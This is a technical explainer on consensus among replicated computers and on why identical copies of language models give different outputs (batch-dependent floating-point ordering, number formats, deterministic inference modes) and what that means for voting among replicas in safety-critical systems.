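Engineers can keep the computers synchronised only if they can bound message delays. In distributed computing theory, an asynchronous network is one where no such bound exists. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol on such a network can guarantee that the computers reach a common decision if even one of them may crash.

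In this example, three computers must all choose the same value, either 0 or 1. If they all start with the same value, they must choose it. A situation is *open* if the order in which messages arrive can still lead to either choice, and *settled* if only one choice remains possible.

Some starting position must be open, meaning that either outcome is still possible. In the sequence of starting values 000, 001, 011 and 111, neighbouring positions differ in the value of only one computer. If every position were settled, the outcome would have to switch from 0 to 1 between two neighbours. But if the computer whose value differs crashes before sending anything, the other two have the same information in both positions and must make the same choice, which contradicts the switch.

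An open situation can also stay open. Suppose that delivering a certain message *m* always settled the choice. Then at some point, delivering *m* immediately would lead to 0, but delivering another message *n* first and then *m* would lead to 1. If the two messages go to different computers, their order makes no difference to the resulting situation, so it can't lead to different choices. If both go to the same computer, their order can affect the other two only through messages from that computer. Because it might have crashed, the other two must be able to decide without those messages, and they will make the same choice whichever message arrived first. Both cases contradict the assumption.

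An unlucky sequence of delays can therefore keep the decision open forever, even if every message eventually arrives and no computer crashes. The possibility of a crash is enough, because the other computers can never safely wait for a silent one or safely ignore it.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that deterministic computers will reach a decision when they must all choose exactly the same value and message delays have no limit. Designers can avoid this limitation by relaxing any of these conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to the brake computers, for example, because their messages arrive within a known time. Where it does apply, a protocol can still decide quickly in nearly every run and ensure that no two healthy computers ever choose differently. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works when a majority of the computers are running and the only crashes occur before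 it starts.

### Ways round the theorem

Protocols for partially synchronous networks assume that message delays will eventually stay within some limit. One computer leads and proposes a decision. If the others don't agree before a time-out, another computer takes over with a longer time-out. Suppose a decision needs 70 milliseconds and the time-outs are 10, 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds. The first three leaders time out after a total of 70 milliseconds, and the fourth succeeds within 140 milliseconds of the start. The computers may fail to reach a decision while the network is unreliable, but they never make conflicting decisions.

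Other protocols use random choices. In each round, the computers exchange votes and, if the votes are split, adopt the result of a shared coin toss. The votes can stay split only if the messages arrive in an order that works against the next toss, and even an attacker who controls the network can't predict that toss. If each round has at least an even chance of producing agreement, the chance of no decision after *k* rounds is at most 1/2^*k*, which is less than one in a billion after 30 rounds.

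*The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols* (Miller, Xia and colleagues, 2016) describes HoneyBadgerBFT, which uses this approach. Each server broadcasts a batch of transactions, and the servers use randomised votes to agree on which batches to include. The protocol tolerates *f* Byzantine servers out of 3*f* + 1 and has no time-outs to tune. Miller and colleagues ran it with more than a hundred servers over a wide-area network. It suits a payment system but not a flight controller with a fixed deadline, because even if thirty rounds are almost certain to suffice, there is no limit on how long a round can last.

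*Approximate agreement* keeps the protocol deterministic but requires the answers only to be close. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) developed methods for it in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Suppose three computers hold pedal readings of 40, 44 and 48, and one of them may crash. Each sends its number to the others, waits for just one reply, and averages that with its own:

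- A hears from B first and gets (40 + 44) / 2 = 42.
- B hears from C first and gets (44 + 48) / 2 = 46.
- C hears from A first and gets (48 + 40) / 2 = 44.

The spread has fallen from 8 to 4. Whichever replies arrive first, any two of these averages differ by at most half the original spread, because any two pairs of the three computers share at least one member. After seven rounds the numbers are within 0.0625 of each other. The computers didn't need to determine whether a silent one had crashed, because each waited for only one of the other two.

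Tolerating Byzantine faults requires more computers and a rule for discarding extreme values, as in the clock correction described earlier. The theorem doesn't apply here because the result can move gradually from one value to another instead of switching from 0 to 1. But if a program tests the result against a limit, the consistent comparison problem returns.

### Almost the same rhythm

Many control systems lie between these extremes. Their clocks are independent but run at nearly the same rate, and messages arrive within a known time. The computer scientist Paul Caspi called such systems *quasi-synchronous*. Each computer repeats its program at its own pace and reads the latest value the others have sent, without waiting for a new one.

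If every computer's cycle lasts between 9.9 and 10.1 milliseconds and a message takes at most 1 millisecond, the value a computer reads is at most 11.1 milliseconds old. For smooth signals, a designer can use this age as the skew in the threshold calculation described earlier. For yes-or-no signals, the designer can count a disagreement as a fault only if it lasts longer than the largest possible skew. These allowances have to cover the worst combination of skew and movement, and the ones in the A330 that landed in Taipei did not.

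A computer may still miss a value or read one twice. That hardly matters for a pedal position, but it does for a command such as "move one step". *A Protocol for Loosely Time-Triggered Architectures* (Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues, 2002) describes a remedy. The sender keeps each value available long enough for every receiver to read it, and attaches a bit that flips with each new value in the sequence. With the cycles above, a sender could hold each value for two cycles, or at least 19.8 milliseconds. Even if delivery times vary by a millisecond, the value remains available for at least 18.8 milliseconds, and every receiver reads at least once every 10.1. If the bit has not flipped since the last read, the receiver ignores the value as a repeat. The receivers thus get the same sequence without synchronised clocks, but at half the rate.

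### Deciding how long to wait

All these designs trade waiting time against differences between the replicas. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this trade-off. Under the CAP theorem, when a network splits into parts that can't communicate, the system must give up either *consistency* (agreement on shared values) or *availability* (the ability to respond) until the split ends. The paper replaces the split with a measured delay, because a split is the extreme case in which the delay has no limit.

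For a single connection, the relation amounts to

waiting time + permitted age of the data ≥ apparent latency.

Apparent latency includes the network delay, the time to prepare the message, and any difference between the two clocks. If it is 8 milliseconds, a replica can wait 8 milliseconds and use up-to-date data, wait 3 milliseconds and accept data up to 5 milliseconds old, or respond at once with data up to 8 milliseconds old. Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023) use this trade-off in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* to help decide which functions belong in a device, a nearby computer, or a distant data centre.

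*Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) builds on the reactors described earlier and lets programmers set the waiting time for each component. A component processes an event with timestamp *t* as soon as it has received everything up to *t* from all its inputs. If something is missing, it proceeds anyway when its clock reaches *t* + *maxwait*. All replicas process events in the same order if *maxwait* is at least as long as the largest apparent latency. A shorter setting lets them respond sooner, but a message may arrive too late, in which case the component runs a fault routine for it.

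Sometimes a system should wait indefinitely for a missing input. Before takeoff, cabin crew arm an aircraft's doors so that opening one inflates an evacuation slide. At the gate, they look through a window for the boarding ramp before disarming the door. Paladino and colleagues consider an automatic door that relies on a camera to detect the ramp. If the request to open arrives before the camera's report, the door should stay closed until the report arrives, however long that takes. Passengers may have to wait, but that is better than opening an armed door or one with no ramp outside. A closed door would be dangerous in an emergency, so the crew would still need a manual way to open it.

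### Which design suits which system

Few moving vehicles can safely do nothing while their computers try to agree. The computers of an unstable fighter, for example, can't wait indefinitely. If its designers can bound every delay, synchronisation gives the computers identical outputs by a fixed time. If the exchanges would take too long, the computers can calculate in parallel, as IGOR does, or use independent channels and let the actuators combine the commands. A protocol that may not reach agreement for an indefinite time suits systems that can safely do nothing, such as a payment service that can hold a transaction until the network recovers.

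Distance also limits the choice. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a message between replicas 2,000 kilometres apart takes at least 10 milliseconds. Two rounds take at least 20, which is the longest that some advanced jet engines can go without a correct command. Replicas for fast control therefore have to be close together, usually in the same vehicle, where engineers can also control the network. Over public networks between cities, messages would often exceed any delay limit short enough to be useful, so partially synchronous or randomised protocols are the better choice.

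The choice depends as much on the kind of output as on the timing. An actuator can safely combine slightly different commands for a rudder angle or a brake force, so unsynchronised channels can work well for these outputs if their programs have few switching points and little memory. Channels must agree exactly when they choose a control mode, shut a valve or release a parachute. The AFTI/F-16 had smooth outputs, but seven of the nine failures that Regenie and colleagues count arose when its channels switched submodes at different times.

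A vehicle can also use both synchronised and asynchronous designs for different jobs. On the F-8, the synchronised computers ran the more complicated control modes, while REBUS provided three simple, independent channels as a backup for flying home.

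## Why do identical copies of a neural network give different outputs, and can this be prevented?

Synchronised clocks and agreed inputs keep conventional replicas identical because every healthy computer then performs the same operations in the same order. A trained neural network is also a fixed calculation. Its weights (the numbers it learned) stay constant, and it mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. Yet on the processors that run large networks, two copies with the same weights and input often give outputs that don't match bit for bit, because the software rearranges the additions to save time.

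Most measurements of this effect come from large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Randomness by choice

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random. If "stop" has a probability of 70 per cent and "slow" has 30 per cent, two copies that draw independently will disagree 42 per cent of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

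Designers can also keep the randomness and give every copy the same random numbers, as the state machine approach requires. Each copy generates them from a shared starting value, called a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from numerical variation, which a seed doesn't remove. Suppose two copies both draw 0.7000 and choose "stop" if that number is below the probability of "stop". If one calculates the probability as 0.7001 and the other as 0.6999, the first chooses "stop" and the second chooses "slow". Small numerical differences can also change the choice in greedy decoding when the top two scores are nearly equal.

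### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

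Near 1e20, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different results, all within about 1e-16 of zero.

Identical copies make the same rounding errors unless something changes the order in which they add numbers. The order can change on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that runs large networks on many cores at once, if each core adds its result to a shared total when it finishes, since the fastest core can vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this common explanation is rarely the cause in language models. The kernels that a language model uses to generate text (small programs that each carry out one operation,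 such as a matrix multiplication) don't normally add numbers in order of arrival. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

### How other people's requests change a result

A server saves time by processing requests from several users in one batch. The batch size affects how a kernel divides its work, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers.

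Suppose a GPU has eight cores and keeps three significant digits, like the computer in the consistent comparison problem. Each request needs the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With eight requests in the batch, each core handles one sum, adds from left to right and gets 100. With only four requests, half the cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum between two cores. One core adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100. The other adds 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 0.8. The two results add up to 100.8, which rounds to 101.

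The kernel is deterministic, since the same batch always gives the same results. But users see and control only their own request in the batch, so to them the answer to an unchanged question varies with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab calls the missing property batch invariance and notes that servers that run on CPUs instead of GPUs can lack it too.

The order of addition can change in several other ways:

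- **Caching.** A server may store intermediate results for the earlier part of a text. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, it processes 128 new tokens in four blocks. With 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones, some kernels handle the two groups separately, which takes three blocks and then two. The same text then gets a different sequence of additions.
- **Several chips.** When a model spans several GPUs, they have to add up their partial results. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, note that in one common method, which passes the results round a ring, the order depends on a token's position in the batch.
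- **Kernel choice.** Software libraries pick different kernels for different chips. Some run a speed test on the spot and keep the fastest version. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of Nvidia GPU for nine typical matrix shapes. All three selected the same version for only three of the shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the selection for one of the nine.
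- **Hardware.** Modern GPUs have special units for multiplying small matrices, called tensor cores. Nvidia doesn't document how they round internally, and their behaviour differs between generations.

In some large models, outputs can also differ for a reason other than rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch if each expert has a limited capacity. For example, if an expert accepts four tokens and five tokens rank it first, one of them must go to a different expert. Fixing the order of addition wouldn't prevent this, because different weights now process that token. Rounding can also change which expert is chosen when two have almost the same score.

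### When a tiny difference changes a decision

Most of these numerical differences don't change the output. If the best token scores 12 and the second-best scores 8, an error of 0.01 leaves the choice unchanged. The choice can change only if the error in the gap between the two scores is larger than the gap. If the scores are 12.00 and 11.98, an error of 0.03 in favor of the second token is enough to change the choice.

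The number format determines how large these errors are. Large models often use 16-bit formats because they need less memory. BF16, a common one, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. For values between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. Scores of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20, so the software has to break a tie that rounding created. Another 16-bit format, FP16, has finer steps in this range and keeps the two scores distinct.

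In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and again in FP16, using greedy decoding on the same hardware. The outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of these, the top two scores for the next token were exactly equal in BF16 at the step they examined. The median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 in the problems where the outputs differed, compared with 5.9 in those where they matched.

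Rounding the scores more coarsely before comparing them does not help. Du and colleagues rounded them to multiples of a small step, which had no effect on how often the outputs agreed. Rounding the temperatures in the chemical plant failed for a similar reason.

Cooper and colleagues measured both the gaps and the errors. They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the three types of GPU. Typical gaps between the top two scores were 4 to 19, but about 1 per cent of tokens had a gap below 0.1. Changing the GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 when the models calculated in BF16. For small gaps, the probability that a gap is below *x* is roughly ρ*x*, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. A shift of size *d* then changes the token with a probability of about

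*p* = ½ × ρ × *d*,

where the half appears because only a shift in one direction can reverse the order. With ρ = 0.1 and *d* = 0.063, *p* is about 0.003. The chance that at least one of *L* tokens changes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, which is about 47 per cent for 200 tokens and 96 per cent for 1,000. An event that affects one token in 300 therefore affects almost every long answer.

This calculation treats the gap and the shift as independent. Cooper and colleagues compared a fuller version with their measurements, and the predicted rate was typically about 1.5 times the measured one. The calculation is accurate enough to show why higher precision helps but doesn't solve the problem. If *d* falls by a factor of ten, so does *p*, but *p* reaches zero only when *d* does.

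### One token, then a different text

A language model adds each token it generates to its input and uses the longer text to generate the next one, so the text is part of the model's state. A changed word stays in the text, whereas the halving rule in the brake computers gradually removed a difference between two copies. If one copy outputs "turn left" and another outputs "turn right", they calculate the rest of the sentence from different inputs and would produce different texts even with perfect arithmetic.

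Gond and colleagues measured how quickly a model's answers diverge when requests are batched. They ran 350 requests through a model with 8 billion parameters one at a time, then again with batching. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens at the beginning. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

A network that takes one camera image and outputs one label has no such feedback. A near-tie might change the label for that image, but the next image starts a new calculation, so the difference lasts only if another part of the program stores it.

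Outputs that differ in wording can still give the same result. Du and colleagues ran a model with 3 billion parameters in both number formats and had it write short programs. Only 26.2 per cent of the programs were identical, but 97.6 per cent gave the same test outcome. Results differed more often in mathematics, where changing the format turned the same model's right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19 per cent of problems.

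### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of batching by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are true. This split produced only two groups, so later near-ties must have produced the rest of the 80 versions.

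The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, even though the experiment used only one prompt. It also suggests that expert capacity didn't affect these answers, since new kernels would not have removed its effect.

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order however many requests it handles at once. For matrix multiplication, the lab uses one fixed kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduces speed by about 20 per cent. The attention calculation, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, is harder because the kernel must often divide a long text between cores to be fast enough. In ordinary kernels, the number of pieces depends on the workload, so a text of 1,000 tokens might be divided into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant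 kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, it always divides that text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

The lab measured how much determinism slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 requests for answers of about 100 tokens. The normal software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, or 62 per cent longer than normal.

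### Deterministic modes in ordinary software

Engineers soon added this method to SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of 50 trials each, in which prompts were batched with various others. One prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every test produced only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode also works above temperature zero, because SGLang replaced the usual sampling function, whose results depend on batching, with one that calculates random numbers from each request's seed.

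SGLang's deterministic mode increased processing time by an average of 34 per cent with two of the three attention kernels that LMSYS tested. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues later found that SGLang generated 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second in this mode.

The loss of speed can be larger when only some users need repeatable answers. In one test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests in normal mode. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

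LLM-42 keeps the fast kernels and checks the results afterwards. Suppose it has generated three new tokens for a request whose output must be repeatable. It runs the model again over those positions, always with the same number of tokens in the calculation, so that the kernels add numbers in the same order every time. If the check gives the same three tokens, LLM-42 releases them. If only the first matches, it keeps that one, takes the second from the check, and discards the third. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, because small differences there could change a later token.

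When one request in 11 had to be deterministic, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, close to the normal rate. When every request had to be deterministic, it recomputed at most 11 per cent of the tokens in the workloads tested. The method works because most tokens pass the check. An answer with many near-ties may take longer.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes that program's mode as a beta version. vLLM at first supported only Nvidia's H and B series of data-centre GPUs, but the mode now also runs on older Nvidia GPUs and on some AMD and Intel chips. A separate version of vLLM supports Ascend processors. The developers have tested the mode on dozens of models, including mixture-of-experts models, which SGLang's mode did not support when LMSYS described it. When a model spans several GPUs, vLLM adds their partial results in a fixed order. It doesn't yet guarantee this for data whose size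 is not a multiple of 16 bytes, though all the models on the tested list meet this condition.

Users have found exceptions. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the first version of vLLM's batch-invariant mode on several small models, and none was batch-invariant on their machines. They had not tested the model for which the developers claimed success. A personal blog post by monishver11, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that sometimes failed on one type of GPU and passed on others. These reports are informal and the software changes quickly, but an engineer who depends on batch invariance should test it with the exact model, chip and software version the system will use.

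### Different chips, formats and software

Batch-invariant kernels make a result repeatable on one type of chip with one version of the software. Replicas may not be so uniform. An operator may replace a failed GPU with a newer type, or choose different types on purpose so that they don't share a design error. Cooper and colleagues and Du and colleagues measured how often greedy outputs differ when one condition changes:

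| What changed | Outputs that differed |
|---|---|
| Type of Nvidia GPU (A100, L40S or H100) | 31 to 100% of problems |
| Number format (BF16 or FP16) | 49 to 100% of prompts |
| Mix of requests in a batch, on the same GPU | 0 to 25% of comparisons |

The ranges cover different models and tasks. Long reasoning tasks tended to fall at the upper end, as the calculation with *L* tokens would predict. In the number format experiments, repeated runs within each format matched bit for bit, so testing only one format would have shown no variation.

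The program that runs the model can also affect its output. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five such programs with a reference program, using the same weights, GPU and number format, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. On a set of mathematics problems, one model scored 78.5 per cent with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with another. Each program gave that model the same score under all twelve seeds, so repeating the test on one program would not have revealed the gap. In a separate test, the share of harmful prompts that got past the model's safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs.

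Rounding only partly explains these gaps. Pape and colleagues also found that the programs had different default settings for processing the scores. An operator who knows about these settings can correct them, but until then, copies running on two of these programs perform different calculations.

Calculating more precisely can reduce numerical differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, LayerCast reduced the share of problems with different outputs on different GPUs to about 0.5 per cent or less. The GPUs still added numbers in different orders, so they rarely calculated exactly the same scores, but their errors were too small to change many tokens.

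To reduce computation, Du and colleagues recalculated only the last step of the model in FP32, and only when the top two scores were almost equal. This raised the share of matching outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU and added less than 4 per cent to the run time. The gain disappeared with batches of eight or more requests, when most of the error came from earlier in the model.

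### Fixing the order on every chip

A stricter remedy is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a library, RepOps, that does this. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU calculate entries in parallel, in any order, but adds the products within each entry one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine.

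Arun and colleagues benchmarked RepOps on four Nvidia GPUs. It took 58 per cent longer than ordinary software to run a model with 1 billion parameters on an A100, and 218 per cent longer on an older T4. With a model of 8 billion parameters on a larger A100, it took 98 per cent longer. RepOps supported only FP32 and models that fit on one GPU.

They were designed to check work done by companies that a client doesn't trust. The client gives the same job to two companies. If the results differ, a referee compares short checksums of their intermediate results to find the first operation where they diverge, then recalculates only that operation to identify the company with the wrong result. When two brake computers disagree, their outputs alone don't show which one is wrong, but a trusted referee can find out by repeating one small step. This works only if honest companies always produce identical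 bits. The search also takes several exchanges and some recalculation, so it suits an audit better than a control cycle.

Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, also fixes the order but runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It reads the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32, using the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units instead of its tensor cores because the ordinary units follow a published standard exactly. The matrix sizes alone determine how it splits each sum, so every GPU splits it the same way.

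In a direct test, the matrix multiplications matched bit for bit on all three types of GPU. Only one of twelve combinations of model and task still showed a difference between GPUs, and only in a single problem, where one token out of 381,426 was an exact tie on the H100 but not on the other two. The attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't control, caused this difference.

The generated text matched more often than the model's scores did. The H100's gap between the top two scores matched the other GPUs' to the last bit for only about 10 per cent of tokens. Such small mismatches rarely change the text, but they could matter to a program that compares the model's scores with a threshold. Checking that two copies write the same text is therefore a weaker test than checking that they are in identical states.

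### Small networks on embedded processors

Many safety-critical tasks need only a small network, such as one that estimates a quantity from a few sensors. Its outputs are much easier to reproduce exactly, because an embedded processor can run the network as an ordinary program. The program handles one input at a time, so other users' requests cannot change the batch. Engineers can choose the order of every addition before the system goes into service.

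If a network has 100 inputs, 50 units in a middle layer and 10 outputs, and every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, it needs 100 × 50 + 50 × 10 = 5,500 multiplications, whatever the input values are. If each multiplication and the addition that follows it together take at most 10 nanoseconds, this work takes at most 55 microseconds. Engineers can add the time for memory access and other operations to get an upper limit on the whole network's running time, called its worst-case execution time.

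Code generators automate this work. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a tool that converts networks into predictable C code and evaluates it on Patmos, a processor optimised for calculating worst-case execution times. ACETONE, a framework for aircraft systems, generates C code that can be certified. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, extend it from one processor core to several. They treat the parts of the network as tasks that depend on one another and use an optimisation method to schedule them across the cores. They check the result with worst-case execution time analysis and measurements.

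With a schedule fixed in advance, a network can run on several cores and still add numbers in the same order every time. But generated C code doesn't guarantee identical bits on every processor, because compilers differ and two math libraries may round an exponential differently. Using the same processor and compiled program in every replica avoids both problems. Engineers can also convert the network to integer arithmetic, because adding integers gives the same total in any order unless the total becomes too large to store. The conversion changes the network slightly, so they have to test its accuracy again.

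These methods suit networks that fit on such processors. A language model with billions of parameters needs far more memory and computing power, so it usually runs on the kinds of hardware and software that cause the variation.

### Repeatable, but not necessarily right or on time

A network with repeatable outputs can still make the same mistakes each time. One of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested solved 93.93 per cent of a set of mathematics problems with LayerCast and the same share with ReproFuse. A fixed order of addition made its outputs more consistent between GPUs but no more accurate.

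Replicas that give identical outputs for identical inputs may still disagree when their inputs differ slightly. Cooper and colleagues discovered this by accident when their tests ran past midnight. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so some runs had a different date, and up to 37.6 per cent of outputs differed between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. The arithmetic was working correctly on different inputs. *Variational Routing* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity inside mixture-of-experts models, where small random changes to a token's internal representation made the router's choice of experts much less consistent. This experiment added noise on purpose, so it doesn't measure how often rounding alone changes the choice. But replicas with separate cameras or microphones constantly receive slightly different inputs, and batch-invariant kernels can't make their outputs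 match.

A repeatable answer can also arrive late. Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 12 requests per second in deterministic mode. Half the answers took more than 4.64 seconds, and one in a hundred took more than 28. At 18 requests per second, these times rose to 10.6 and 71.1 seconds. Normal mode was faster, with a median of 2.84 seconds at the higher rate, but one in a hundred answers still took more than 17.4 seconds. An operator can limit the length of an answer and reserve a GPU for one task, which removes much of the queueing. But to set a decision point, the designer still needs a proven limit on how long the calculation itself can take, which deterministic mode doesn't provide.

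## What is lost when nondeterministic learned components are replicated and put to a vote?

If engineers can't make copies of a neural network match bit for bit, they can still vote on the copies' outputs, but they gain much less from the vote than they would with conventional replicas. A disagreement no longer shows that something has broken, a vote among healthy copies may have no winner, and combining two good decisions can produce a bad one. The copies' internal states also diverge, and rerunning an incident may give a different result.

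We can estimate these losses for a car with several copies of a network that monitors the road and decides ten times a second whether to continue, brake or swerve.

### Disagreement stops being evidence of a fault

If healthy copies disagree harmlessly once in 10,000 decisions and make ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, the voter raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. In Lala and Harper's example, a channel fails about once in 10,000 hours, so three channels have one real failure in about 3,300 hours. The voter raises about 12,000 false alarms in that time, so a single alarm gives a mechanic almost no reason to suspect the hardware.

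The voter could ignore a disagreement until it has lasted for three decisions. But harmless disagreements tend to cluster, so three in a row would occur more often than the once in about 28 million hours expected if they were independent. A copy that narrowly classifies a distant shape as a pedestrian will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, because the image has hardly changed. When one copy of a language model writes a different word from the others, it continues from a different text, so its later words may differ too.

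### Healthy copies that can't form a quorum

Protocols that tolerate a Byzantine fault with four replicas typically act only when three replicas match. Suppose one replica is silent and each of the other three independently gives the usual answer 90 per cent of the time. All three then give it in 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of decisions, and matches on an unusual answer add at most 0.1 percentage points. The car therefore has no agreed command in more than a quarter of decisions, even though only one replica has failed.

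Designing for more faults makes this worse. A group of 3*f* + 1 replicas with *f* of them silent needs all the remaining 2*f* + 1 to match:

| Faults tolerated | Replicas that must match | Quorum if each gives the usual answer 90% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 48% | 93% | 99.3% |

Even 99.7 per cent leaves the car without a quorum 108 times an hour.

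*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often language models repeated their own answers when given the same scenario. It put 756 scenarios from economic games to each model five times, at a temperature of 1.0. All five answers matched in 92.7 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 61.4 per cent for GPT-5. In 4.9 per cent of GPT-5's scenarios, no answer had a majority. Answers matched less often when the models had to choose a number than when they had to choose between two actions. Sampling at this temperature is deliberately random, so copies that always pick the highest-scoring token would probably match more often.

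A simple majority of three replicas is easier to reach, but it can give a faulty replica the casting vote. Suppose two healthy replicas each independently output "brake" 90 per cent of the time and "swerve" otherwise. They disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of decisions, and the faulty replica's vote can then select the worse command. If the healthy replicas were deterministic and had the same inputs, they would always agree and outvote the faulty one.

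### Two good plans that make a bad one

If an obstacle blocks the lane, one healthy copy may steer 30 degrees left and another 30 degrees right. Either command avoids the obstacle, but averaging them sends the vehicle straight into it.

Mid-value selection, which worked well for a pedal reading, can also fail when a decision consists of several numbers:

| | Steering | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Replica A | 30 degrees left | None |
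| Replica B | 30 degrees right | None |
| Replica C | Straight ahead | Full |
| Middle value of each | Straight ahead | None |

All three plans are safe, but the car drives into the obstacle without braking.

The voter can avoid such mixtures by choosing one complete plan. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which several evaluators score every agent's answer. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all of them, which a minority of malicious evaluators can't move far. If it then adopts the answer with the best score, it combines the scores while keeping each plan intact. But the car also has to keep track of which plan it has started. If it chooses again ten times a second, it may alternate between left and right and still hit the obstacle.

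### Memories that drift apart

Suppose replicas A and B plan to pass an obstacle on the left and replica C plans to pass it on the right. The vote selects left, but C's memory still contains its own plan, so C's next output starts from that plan. The designer can overwrite C's plan with the winning one. But if C is a language model, its memory also contains the notes and reasoning that led it to choose the right, and these may still influence later decisions.

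If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a lasting difference between the replicas, the probability that they still share the same state after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Once their states differ, checksums can no longer reveal corrupted memory, and a replica that restarts has no single correct state to copy.

State machine replication assumes deterministic steps and so excludes nondeterministic learned components, as *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out. The paper adds that existing methods for merging conflicting data work on bytes or fields and ignore their meaning. If one copy records that a bridge is closed and another that it is closed only to lorries, such a method might keep both records without detecting the conflict. The paper proposes rules for keeping the agents' beliefs consistent rather than their exact memory.

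### Incidents that don't repeat

Suppose the car brakes hard on an empty road, and its network makes that mistake once in 10,000 runs on the same input. Investigators who rerun the recorded input 1,000 times have about a 10 per cent chance of reproducing the mistake. They need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance, and another 30,000 without a failure to be similarly confident that a repair has worked.

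A log of the outputs records what each copy decided, but investigators also want to know what would have changed the decision. If they remove a shadow from the picture and the car no longer brakes when they rerun the system, the shadow may have been the cause, or the result may have changed even with the shadow left in.

For repeatable experiments with language-model agents, *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* recommends archiving the prompts, model version, temperature, random seed, retry settings and serving-software revision. Unless the serving software is batch-invariant, investigators would also need to know which other requests shared the batch.

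### What reproducible inference restores

Batch-invariant software or a fixed order of addition restores most of what the vote has lost, but only if the replicas also receive the same inputs:

| Property | Replicas share the same inputs | Each replica has its own sensors |
|---|---|---|
| A disagreement proves a fault | Restored | Still lost |
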